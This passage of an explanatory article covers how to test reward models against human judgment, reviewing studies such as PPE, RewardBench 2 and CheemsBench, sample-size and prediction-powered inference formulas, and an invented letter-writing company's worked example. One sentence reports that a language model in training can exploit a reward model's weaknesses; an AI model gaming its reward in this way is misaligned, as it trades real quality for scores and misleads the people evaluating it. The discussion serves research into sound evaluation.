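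Researchers can compare benchmarks by training language models with different reward models and checking which benchmark predicted how the trained models rank. This test is expensive, and it may not settle whether agreement with people makes a better reward model, because the result depends on how the trained models are graded. A benchmark of Arena votes has an advantage if Arena visitors grade the models, and a benchmark of right answers has an advantage if a program checks for right answers.

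### Nine reward models, nine trained chat models

Frick and colleagues ran the expensive test in September 2024. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each one to train its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. They gathered 8,000 prompts. Arena supplied 7,000, and two tests of knowledge and mathematics supplied 500 each.
2. The untrained Llama model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, with varying amounts of randomness.
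3. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. Its top answer to a prompt became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in its ranking, and the draw was the same for all nine reward models.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained one copy of Llama on each of the nine sets of pairs.
5. For six days, Arena visitors compared the nine copies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

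All nine copies were trained on the same prompts and answers with the same settings, so only the reward model and chance could make them differ. The table shows each copy's Arena score and its reward model's accuracy on the half of PPE with checkable answers.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
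| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| none (unaltered Llama-3.1-8B) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
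| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced chat models that scored slightly below the starting model. The differences are within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that training with these four didn't help. The best trained model scored 38 points above the starting model, which on Arena's scale means winning about 55% of their direct comparisons. For comparison, the unaltered 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1228.

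Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. They report a correlation of up to 0.77, rising to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. RewardBench rank correlated negatively with the scores. The chat model trained with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which got 93.8% on RewardBench, scored 1173, while the one trained with Athene-RM-8B, which got 84.8%, scored 1209.

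How closely a reward model's ranking of whole chat models matched voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome of DPO training. The early Skywork model that ranked the 20 PPE chat models so well is an example. DPO learns from single pairs, so the reward model's errors don't cancel out as they do when it ranks whole models.

### How far the result reaches

This is one of the few studies in which people judged the outcome. But they were Arena visitors, like the people whose votes made up the benchmark, and most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the benchmark's pairs. The experiment shows that predicting Arena votes helps a developer win Arena votes, but not whether it also helps with other people.

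Style accounted for some of what the votes predicted. When Frick and colleagues recalculated the scores with Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, the best copy's lead over the untrained model shrank from 38 points to 32. The scores' correlation with accuracy on the votes fell slightly, while their correlation with accuracy on checkable answers did not change.

The correlation of 0.77 is also based on only nine models, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Much of it depends on the two Athene models, which agreed with the most votes (66.6% and 64.6%) and led to the two best chat models. Among the other seven, agreement with votes is much less closely related to the chat model's score. OffsetBias agreed with only 59.2% of the votes and led to a score of 1200, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.4% and led to 1176. Four of the researchers behind PPE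 had also worked on Athene, so the reward models that did best came partly from the same people as the test.

The negative correlation with RewardBench should also be interpreted cautiously. Frick and colleagues selected reward models with high RewardBench scores, and small differences within such a narrow group are weak evidence of which model is better. The result doesn't suggest that a developer should choose a reward model for its low score.

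DPO is an offline method, so the reward model labels a fixed set of answers once, before training starts. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may require different qualities in a reward model, and that their result applies to one base model and one method.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning disagree

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models with best-of-N selection. An early version of Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions predicted the results best, and scores on its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding well.

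No people judged these answers: a program can mark six of the seven tests, and an LLM judges the seventh, AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark also measures correctness, so its scores mostly predicted how many answers would be correct. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among PPE's nine strong models. Malik and colleagues also had to use a fairly weak chat model, because stronger ones answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice of reward model mattered less.

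They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Each run started from the same early version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1% on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by their relationship to this starting model. "Same lineage" means that the reward model was also built from a version of Tülu 3 8B. All figures are percentages.

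| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–63.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 36.2–62.2 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 61.0–61.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 63.2–63.5 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

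The reward models in the last row have the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best answers out of 16, but training with them hardly improved the language model. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the shortfall remained. Tülu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both built from the same Llama base model, so even models that share a base can be a poor match.

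Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores made no visible difference to the language models trained with them. One reward model scored 49.8% on RewardBench 2 and another 68.5%, but their language models ended within half a point of each other. A reward model apparently has to be good enough, but beyond that point its match with the language model matters more than its benchmark score.

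Agreement with human votes was no better at predicting the PPO results, but it predicted the best-of-N results surprisingly well. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, accuracy on the PPE votes correlates at 0.88 with the best-of-16 results of the other 14, compared with 0.65 for accuracy on RewardBench 2. For the PPO results, both correlations are negative (−0.29 and −0.72), because the Llama-based reward models score well on both benchmarks but gave poor results in PPO. A comparison of 14 related models can't show which benchmark is better. But nearly all the best-of-16 tests score answers on correctness, so a reward model that predicts votes well can also be good at finding correct answers.

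Lineage did not have the same effect in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model derives from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training, but it brought no benefit. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from an unrelated family but produced the third-best copy. The training method may explain the difference, since with DPO, the reward model never scores the new kinds of answer that appear during training.

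Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants a reward model for best-of-N can take one from the top of a benchmark. For PPO, they advise copying the top model's training recipe and applying it to the developer's own language model.

### The same questions with human and GPT-4o labels

PPE and RewardBench differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of human labels. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs in CheemsBench, their Chinese-language test set, so that the two versions differed only in who chose the winners. They scored 26 open reward models on both versions, and on RewardBench and RMB, and compared the scores with three sets of best-of-32 results.

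People judged one of the three sets of results. Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of 87 new Chinese instructions, and annotators marked all 2,784 answers as better or worse than a fixed answer from the same model. Wen and colleagues could then calculate any reward model's win rate from the answers it picked. The other two sets came from MT-Bench and a Chinese version of it, where GPT-4o graded the selected answers.

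The human-labelled versions predicted all three sets of results better than the GPT-4o versions, RewardBench or RMB did. The MT-Bench results are more persuasive than the rest because the human labels predicted the grades better even though GPT-4o supplied them, which should have given its own labels an advantage.

Human taste alone can't easily explain this, because people's particular tastes should not predict GPT-4o's grades well. A more likely reason is that the carefully reconciled human labels were more accurate than GPT-4o's labels, which often contradicted one another. The comparison therefore favours careful human labels over one model's labels from 2024. It is weaker evidence about single votes from strangers, or about the much stronger LLM judges available now. The human-judged result also comes from only 87 prompts, so each reward model's win rate has a standard error of about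 five percentage points.

### Constructed pairs that beat real votes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for answers that should suit a particular person. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with notes on what the person who asked wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed those notes and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators gave both similar marks for accuracy and relevance, but for meeting the person's needs they gave almost 5 out of 5 to the answers that followed the notes and about 1.5 to the others.

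Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to guide a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, through best-of-16 selection and PPO. They compared the results with each reward model's scores on their own benchmark and on two sets of human preferences, one from Arena and one from PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from people in many countries. The table gives the rank correlations.

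| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, selected for personal questions | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, selected for personal questions | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Constructed pairs | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The constructed pairs give higher correlations, but none of the correlations is strong. With only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. InternLM2's smallest reward model had the lowest accuracy of the six on the constructed pairs, at about 54%, yet it came second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

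Ma and colleagues also report measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking, and the constructed pairs do much better on these. Most of that advantage comes from one model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, which ranked first on the benchmark and in both sets of results.

Their PPO runs were unstable as well. The runs omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and some of the language models got much worse. On questions about society and culture, the starting model met 14% of the requirements. After training with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, it met 2%, although the same reward model raised the figure for lifestyle questions from 15% to 36%.

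A language model judged these outcomes, using the same notes that had determined the winners in the benchmark. This gives the constructed pairs the kind of advantage that Arena votes had in PPE. Ma and colleagues defend the judge by showing that it agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs were built to differ sharply on the point in question, while the judge's real task was to mark a tiny model's attempts, which probably differ in ways that are much harder to see.

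### Low agreement, similar behaviour

Agreement between human and synthetic labels may matter less if training can reach the same result from either. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged figure instead of a language model. The figure had to learn to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, about 50 people compared every pair of short clips, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic labels came from a hand-written formula that scores the figure's movements.

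In the first round, the formula's label matched the human majority's for 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The next table shows the figure's performance after training on that round, as a share of its performance when trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Same label | Human labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
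| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Running had the lowest agreement and the smallest difference in performance. Some of the disagreements were also mild, because people could declare a tie and the formula never produced one. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that those ties helped. When two clips are equally clumsy, a tie avoids teaching the reward model a false preference.

Performance with synthetic and human labels stayed close until the last round of labels, after which synthetic labels gave better results. For the rest of training, performance on standing reached 0.96 with synthetic labels and 0.61 with human ones. By then the clips resembled the target behaviour, and people found it harder to say which was better. In a separate test, training on the 100 pairs with the strongest consensus among labellers gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs for standing and walking, and similar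 results for running.

Metcalf and colleagues measured the final behaviour with the same formula that had produced the synthetic labels, not with human graders. The late advantage of the synthetic labels is therefore unsurprising, and the early advantage of the human labels is more impressive. The formula is also a perfect judge by definition, unlike any LLM. The study shows that two sets of labels can differ on two in five pairs and still lead to similar behaviour, at least early on. It can't show that this holds for a chatbot, where no formula defines a good answer.

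The late rounds, however, resemble the situation with chatbots. People helped most when the behaviours were obviously different and least when they were all nearly right. Most answers from strong chat models are also nearly right.

### Synthetic preferences that worked for real users

Two methods for personalising language models provide the most direct evidence that synthetic preferences can lead to answers people like. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*). Language models invented 1,500 people of varied ages, places and genders, wrote answers reflecting different viewpoints, and chose the answer each person would prefer. The trained model reads a handful of a user's past choices and answers a new question to suit that user.

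The researchers worked to make the invented people varied and consistent. If a person's description did not settle a choice, such as whether someone who likes vegan recipes would enjoy a steakhouse, a language model picked an answer and added the missing detail to the description. All later labels for that person had to fit that detail.

To test the result with people, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants, collected some of their choices, and showed them pairs of answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answer to the original Llama model's 68% of the time. They preferred it 72% of the time to the answer from a model that had learned to imitate the varied answers in the synthetic data without using anyone's choices. The simulated test, in which a language model played the user and judged the answers, overstated FSPO's benefit. Its win rate against the original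 model in that test was 83%, or 90% for a version that first wrote a description of the user.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), gives the reward model itself a way to represent different users. It assumes that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ingredients. The reward model gives each answer several base scores, φ₁ to φ_J, and each user i has a weight λ for every one of them:

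r_i(answer) = λ_i1 × φ₁(answer) + … + λ_iJ × φ_J(answer)

These rewards go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose one base score reflects neat rhyme and another reflects wit. The goldfish couplets get 2 for rhyme and 0 for wit, and the looser poem gets 0 and 2. A reader with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives the couplets 2 points and the looser poem 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that this reader prefers the couplets. A reader with the weights reversed has the same chance of preferring the looser poem. A conventional reward model has to rank the poems the same way for both readers. In practice, the base scores don't come with labels like "rhyme" and "wit", because the reward model learns them from preference data that records who made each choice.

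A new user needs to make only about ten comparisons. The method selects the pair of answers for which its estimate of the user's weights is least certain, so that each choice narrows the estimate as much as possible. Shenfeld and colleagues developed the method partly on users simulated by language models. Real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

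People judged both of these results, and each participant also supplied some of their own choices. Synthetic data can teach a model how tastes vary, but the model still needed a few real answers from each participant to learn that person's taste. The opposing models had no such information, so the win rates reflect the value of knowing the user as well as the quality of the training data. A fairer test of synthetic preferences would train the same personalised model on a similar amount of human preference data and have the same people compare the two versions.

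## How to test a reward model against human judgment

Public benchmarks use other people's votes, other prompts and other models' answers, so a developer has to run its own test to find out whether a reward model suits its users. For example, a company building a letter-writing assistant wants to choose between two reward models, A and B, for training. The company and all its numbers are invented.

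### Whose judgment to measure

The company first has to decide which kind of judgment to test against, because each kind needs its own labels. Customers can say which of two letters they would rather send. A professional editor can say which is better written, and may disagree with the customers. A program can check whether a letter quotes the right invoice number or stays under 200 words.

Expert labels are the hardest to collect again. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, treats human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended answers, but warns that another group of evaluators would give different numbers and that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to its experts. A reward-model test partly avoids the need to go back to the experts. They label pairs of answers, and researchers can use the same labels to score a reward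 model released a year later.

The company chooses customer preference, since customers decide whether to send the letters. It leaves invoice numbers and word limits to a program.

### How many pairs to collect

The company samples prompts from real requests and removes personal details. The model it plans to train writes both letters, with the same randomness setting as in training, so the pairs are as close in quality as the ones the reward model will have to score. The company uses only one pair per prompt. A reward model's errors tend to cluster by prompt, so ten pairs from one prompt are less informative than ten pairs from ten prompts.

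To measure an accuracy p with a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the company needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

pairs. Near 65% accuracy, a margin of three points takes about 970 pairs, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Comparing two reward models takes more. If both are right or both are wrong on a pair, that pair says nothing about which is better. Let D be the share of pairs on which exactly one is right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. Then

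n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With D at 20% and δ at three points, the company needs about 1,740 pairs. Testing each reward model on a separate set of pairs would take nearly 4,000 pairs per model.

Customers may also declare a tie. The company expects a quarter of votes to be ties, so collecting 2,400 votes should leave 1,800 pairs with a winner. It should publish the number of ties along with the accuracy, because dropping ties removes many of the closest pairs and makes the test easier than real use.

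### Several votes on the same pair

The company then picks 300 of the 1,800 pairs at random and shows each to three more customers, who must choose one of the two letters. These customers did not make the original request, so they need a description of the situation. Without it they would disagree more, and the accuracy ceiling would look lower than it is.

| Split among four voters | Pairs | A picks the majority's letter |
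|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 150 | 117 (78%) |
| 3 to 1 | 114 | 71 (62%) |
| 2 to 2 | 36 | – |

Two voters on the same pair always agree in the first row, half the time in the second and a third of the time in the last. Average agreement is therefore 73%, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%.

The number of even splits narrows that range. If voters disagree to the same degree on every pair, about 33 of the 300 pairs should split two to two. If they are unanimous on some pairs and vote at random on the rest, about 61 should. The company finds 36, so the ceiling is close to the top of the range, at roughly 83%. Three votes per pair would not have been enough to distinguish the two patterns, because at 73% agreement both produce the same share of unanimous pairs.

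Reward model A matches 1,188 of the 1,800 votes (66%), and B matches 1,116 (62%). A perfect model would still miss about 17% of the votes, but A misses 34%, so noise in the votes explains at most half of its misses. Exactly one model matches the vote on 360 pairs, A on 216 and B on 144. A's four-point lead has a margin of error of about two points, so it is probably real.

### Diagnostic checks

The company next has an LLM judge label the same 1,800 pairs, and splits the votes by whether the customer chose the longer letter.

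| Agreement with | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| all customers' votes | 66% | 62% |
| the LLM judge | 74% | 81% |
| votes for the longer letter | 68% | 80% |
| votes for the shorter letter | 63% | 37% |

The company would have chosen B if it had used the judge's labels. The judge matches 70% of the customer votes. When the two disagree, B matches the judge 82% of the time and A 63%. Random customer errors affect A and B alike, so the difference suggests that B has learned more of the judge's preferences. Adding constructed pairs, labeled by both the judge and customers, would complete the two-by-two design and show how much the type of pair matters.

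The length split suggests that one of those preferences is for longer letters. Customers chose the longer letter 58% of the time, while B scores it higher 73% of the time. B's overall accuracy is only four percentage points better than always picking the longer letter. The company can split the results the same way by headings, lists or stock phrases.

Length can also distort scores through arithmetic. Some developers use a language model as a reward model by adding up the log-probabilities it assigns to an answer's tokens. Every token adds a negative number, so long answers tend to score lower. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* that most of the models they tested favoured shorter answers. These models did better on pairs about conciseness than on pairs about completeness or about declining to answer when the evidence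 is missing. For their own legal benchmark, Franzone and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens.

The company can use the four-vote sample to split results by quality gap. Reward model A does better on the unanimous pairs than on the divided ones, as it should, but it picks the wrong letter in 33 of the 150 unanimous pairs. Differences in taste probably don't explain these errors, so someone at the company should read all 33.

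Pairwise accuracy can miss a fault that appears only when the reward model chooses among many answers. Frick and colleagues test for this on the checkable half of PPE. They increase the number of answers, K, from 1 to 32 and plot how often the reward model's pick is correct. With more answers, there is more likely to be a correct one to pick, but the reward model is also more likely to score a wrong one too highly. On coding questions, many reward models' picks got worse as K grew. The letter company could run the same test on requests with an invoice number.

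The last check is for overlap between the test and the reward models' training data. The company can search for word sequences that appear in both, or change an irrelevant detail of the format, as Zhilin Wang did with JudgeBench. Letters that customers requested after A and B came out don't need this check.

### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

The company plans to retrain A every month and can't collect 1,800 new votes each time. An LLM judge is cheaper, but A agrees with the judge on 74% of pairs and with customers on only 66%, so testing against the judge's labels overstates A's accuracy by eight points.

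A judge with a high agreement rate can still make a large error when estimating a model's score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge's marks match the true ones at rate r, its estimate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r, which is 30 percentage points at 70% agreement.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human sample to measure the judge's error and subtract it. For each pair, let h be 1 if the reward model's choice matches the person's and 0 otherwise. Let g be the same for the judge's choice. With n pairs that have both labels and N pairs that have only the judge's,

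accuracy = (mean of g over the N pairs) − (mean of g − h over the n pairs)

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (g − h) / n + variance of g / N)

Suppose that next month the judge labels 10,600 new pairs, and customers vote on a random 600 of them. They must choose a letter rather than declare a tie, because dropping ties from only those 600 would make them unlike the other 10,000. The retrained A matches the judge on 74% of the 10,000. On the 600, it matches the judge on 75% and customers on 66.5%. A's estimated agreement with customers is 74 − (75 − 66.5), or 65.5%.

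However, the margin of error is 4.4 points, and the 600 votes alone would have given 66.5% with a smaller margin of 3.8 points. The judge disagrees with customers on 30% of pairs, which adds more noise than the 10,000 extra labels remove.

A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

accuracy = (mean of h over the n pairs) + λ × (mean of g over the N pairs − mean of g over the n pairs)

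At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the automatic labels are biased. The best λ is the covariance of g and h, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of g. In the example, this is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 66.2% with a margin of 3.6 points. The 600 votes are then as informative as 650 would be without the judge.

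Gains on real data are larger but still modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied PPI++ to about 16,000 Arena comparisons to rank 20 chat models. Adding GPT-4o mini's labels was equivalent to having 20 to 25% more human votes, and no judge tested in the paper raised the figure above 35%.

Better judges would help only up to a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the best reward models, which may agree with people more often than the available judges do. Noise in the human votes also limits the gain. Even if the company's judge picked the more popular letter every time, it would match only about 83% of single votes, and the 600 votes would be as informative as about 920.

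The correction is valid only if people label a random sample. A company that sends only the difficult pairs to people will measure the judge's error on difficult pairs and apply it to all pairs. Boyeau and colleagues derive a version of the correction that handles some known differences between the pairs people label and the pairs only the judge labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a related case, in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

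Each reward model also needs its own correction. The judge overstates A's accuracy by 8 points and B's by 19. If the company subtracted A's 8 points from B's 81%, it would estimate B's accuracy at 73% and choose the wrong model. Correcting B separately takes no extra votes, because the company can compare the same votes with B's choices.

Developers who grade two chat models don't have this advantage, since each model writes its own answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) rates a judge by the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.18 on a Gemma model's. In one of his results, reusing one model's correction for another led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model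 was better.

Fiedler found that the most fragile method was the older Rogan-Gladen estimator, which divides by the judge's rating and becomes unstable when that rating is low. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than this estimator in large samples.

Model-made labels are acceptable for tracking a reward model between full tests if people label a random sample each time and the company publishes the corrected score. They are a poor basis for choosing between two reward models whose corrected scores are close.

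### Cleaning the training data

If the test finds a fault, the company may want to remove bad labels from its training data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 automatic ways to do this. Some ask an LLM judge whether the label is right, some use reward model scores, and others use rules of thumb such as how complex the prompt is. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimisation on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then used a separate reward model to score the trained models' answers.

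The most reliable method treated a label as suspect if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The table shows the average score after training.

| Dataset | Original data | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
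| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs raised the score on all four datasets, while reversing their labels lowered it on three. Reversing a label by mistake does more harm than losing one example, because it trains the model to prefer the response people rejected. Relying on a single judge was also riskier than using the panel, as removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed lowered the HelpSteer2 score to 5.66. Reversing labels did help in Skywork-Reward-V2, but its filter had learned from human-verified labels.

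Yeh and Li chose the six reward models for their high RewardBench scores, and the grades also came from models. The gains could partly reflect preferences that reward models share, so they are weak evidence that cleaning preference data makes a model agree more with human judgments.

The company should not clean its test set in the same way. Deleting votes that differ from reward models' predictions would raise the measured accuracy of A, B and most similar models without improving any of them.

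### Rubrics and judges as rewards

Many developers in 2026 replace the single preference score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A judge reads the prompt, one answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The reward combines these decisions according to the weights. Unlike a pairwise choice, the decisions show which criteria the answer failed.

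A rubric for a letter of apology might give 5 points for a direct apology, 3 for naming the missed appointment and 2 for staying under 150 words. A short letter with a direct apology and no mention of the appointment gets 7. A short letter that names the appointment but only hints at an apology gets 5. If naming the appointment were worth 6 points, the second letter would score higher, by 8 to 7. So even if the judge is right about every criterion, the point values could make the reward favour the letter that fewer customers would send.

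Validation therefore requires comparing the judge's decisions on single criteria with people's decisions, and checking whether the totals rank pairs of letters as customers do. The company can reuse its 1,800 votes for the second comparison.

Several recent papers publish some form of human check, and the results are mixed:

- *RubricBench* (2026) tests judges with no rubric, with a rubric they write themselves and with one that people wrote. Judges did worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones, and extra computation at the time of judging did not close the gap.
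- *Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics and refines them in two rounds. Its rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with human ones on four benchmarks, the best of the methods compared. It also agreed most often with human preferences, by half a point, but agreement was fairly low for every method. The paper attributes this to the difficult pairs in RubricBench.
- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compares model-written rubrics with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The human version was generally stricter. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from it by 0.115 on average, about as much as they varied between repeated attempts by GPT-5.1 (0.120). This is a check on scoring, and it doesn't show which answers people prefer.

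*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to list the differences between two answers, turn the important ones into a rubric and then judge the answers. Its main results are 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. To measure agreement with people, the paper tests the model on HelpSteer3 pairs on which the human annotators agreed, and the model scores 77.7%. Part of the training data also came from HelpSteer3, so this figure may not hold for other people and tasks.

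The same experiment shows why accuracy alone can mislead. When the training rewarded only the right verdict, accuracy on the HelpSteer3 pairs rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the rate of correct verdicts for the wrong reasons doubled, from 10.8% to 22.5%. Rewarding the reasons as well reduced that rate to 4.6%. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference reasons, so people's reasons may differ.

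Li and colleagues compare Arena's in-house reward model with held-out human votes, which is one of the clearest published checks of a reward model. They also show that the choice of reward model can matter a lot. When they replaced theirs with the public Skywork model, the new ranking of 18 chat models on everyday requests correlated at only 0.25 with the original. In coding, mathematics and expert knowledge, they combined the reward scores with questions that have right answers. There the two rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.99, because both used the same answer key.

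An LLM judge used directly as a reward should be tested the same way as any reward model. The invented company's judge matches 70% of customers' votes, compared with 66% for A, so the judge may be the better choice. But it would have to read every letter written during training, which could cost far more than running A.

### What a benchmark should disclose

"Human preference" can mean one visitor's click or the agreed verdict of several specialists, and "ground truth" can mean a language model's opinion. A reader can interpret an accuracy figure only if the benchmark's developers publish the following:

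- who chose the winners, what instructions they had, and how many people judged each pair;
- which models wrote the answers, and whether anyone planted an error or fixed the winner in advance;
- how many ties and disputed pairs the developers dropped;
- how often people agreed, and the ceiling this implies;
- what share of the labels came from a model, with its version, its instructions and its agreement with a random human sample;
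- the margin of error, and the result of any search for overlap with training data.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) illustrates the fifth item. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its test, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper states that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

Franzone and colleagues also disclose that GPT-OSS-120B chose the winning answers by scoring them against the retrieved legal texts and reference answers. Other LLM judges agreed with 91.7% of these choices and reversed 1.2%. That is good evidence of consistency, but LLM judges can share a bias that only a comparison with lawyers would reveal. The test set has 156 pairs, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

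### Costs, and when to skip human labels

The full test takes 2,400 first votes and 900 repeats, or 3,300 votes in total. At an assumed $2 each, they would cost $6,600. That price per vote is at the lower end of Lambert's estimate for human labels, and expert votes would cost more. Labels from an LLM judge for the same 2,400 pairs would cost about $24, at one cent each. The price has fallen since 2023, when *JudgeLM* spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or four cents each.

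In the monthly test, 10,600 judge labels cost $106 and add as much information as 50 human votes, which cost $100. With a judge this weak, the company might as well buy the votes. Judge labels would be worth paying for if the judge matched customers more often.

The company can skip human labels where a program can check the answer. Human votes on a sum or an invoice number would cost more and add errors, because people overlook mistakes. For the checkable half of PPE, Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. They also discard most questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Below 10%, a right answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning, and above 90%, the question is too easy.

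The company can build the same kind of test from requests with an invoice number. It still has to read a sample of the program's decisions, since a simple program may reject a correct number that is missing a hyphen. It should report these results separately from the customers' votes, because a letter can contain every required detail and the customer still would not send it.
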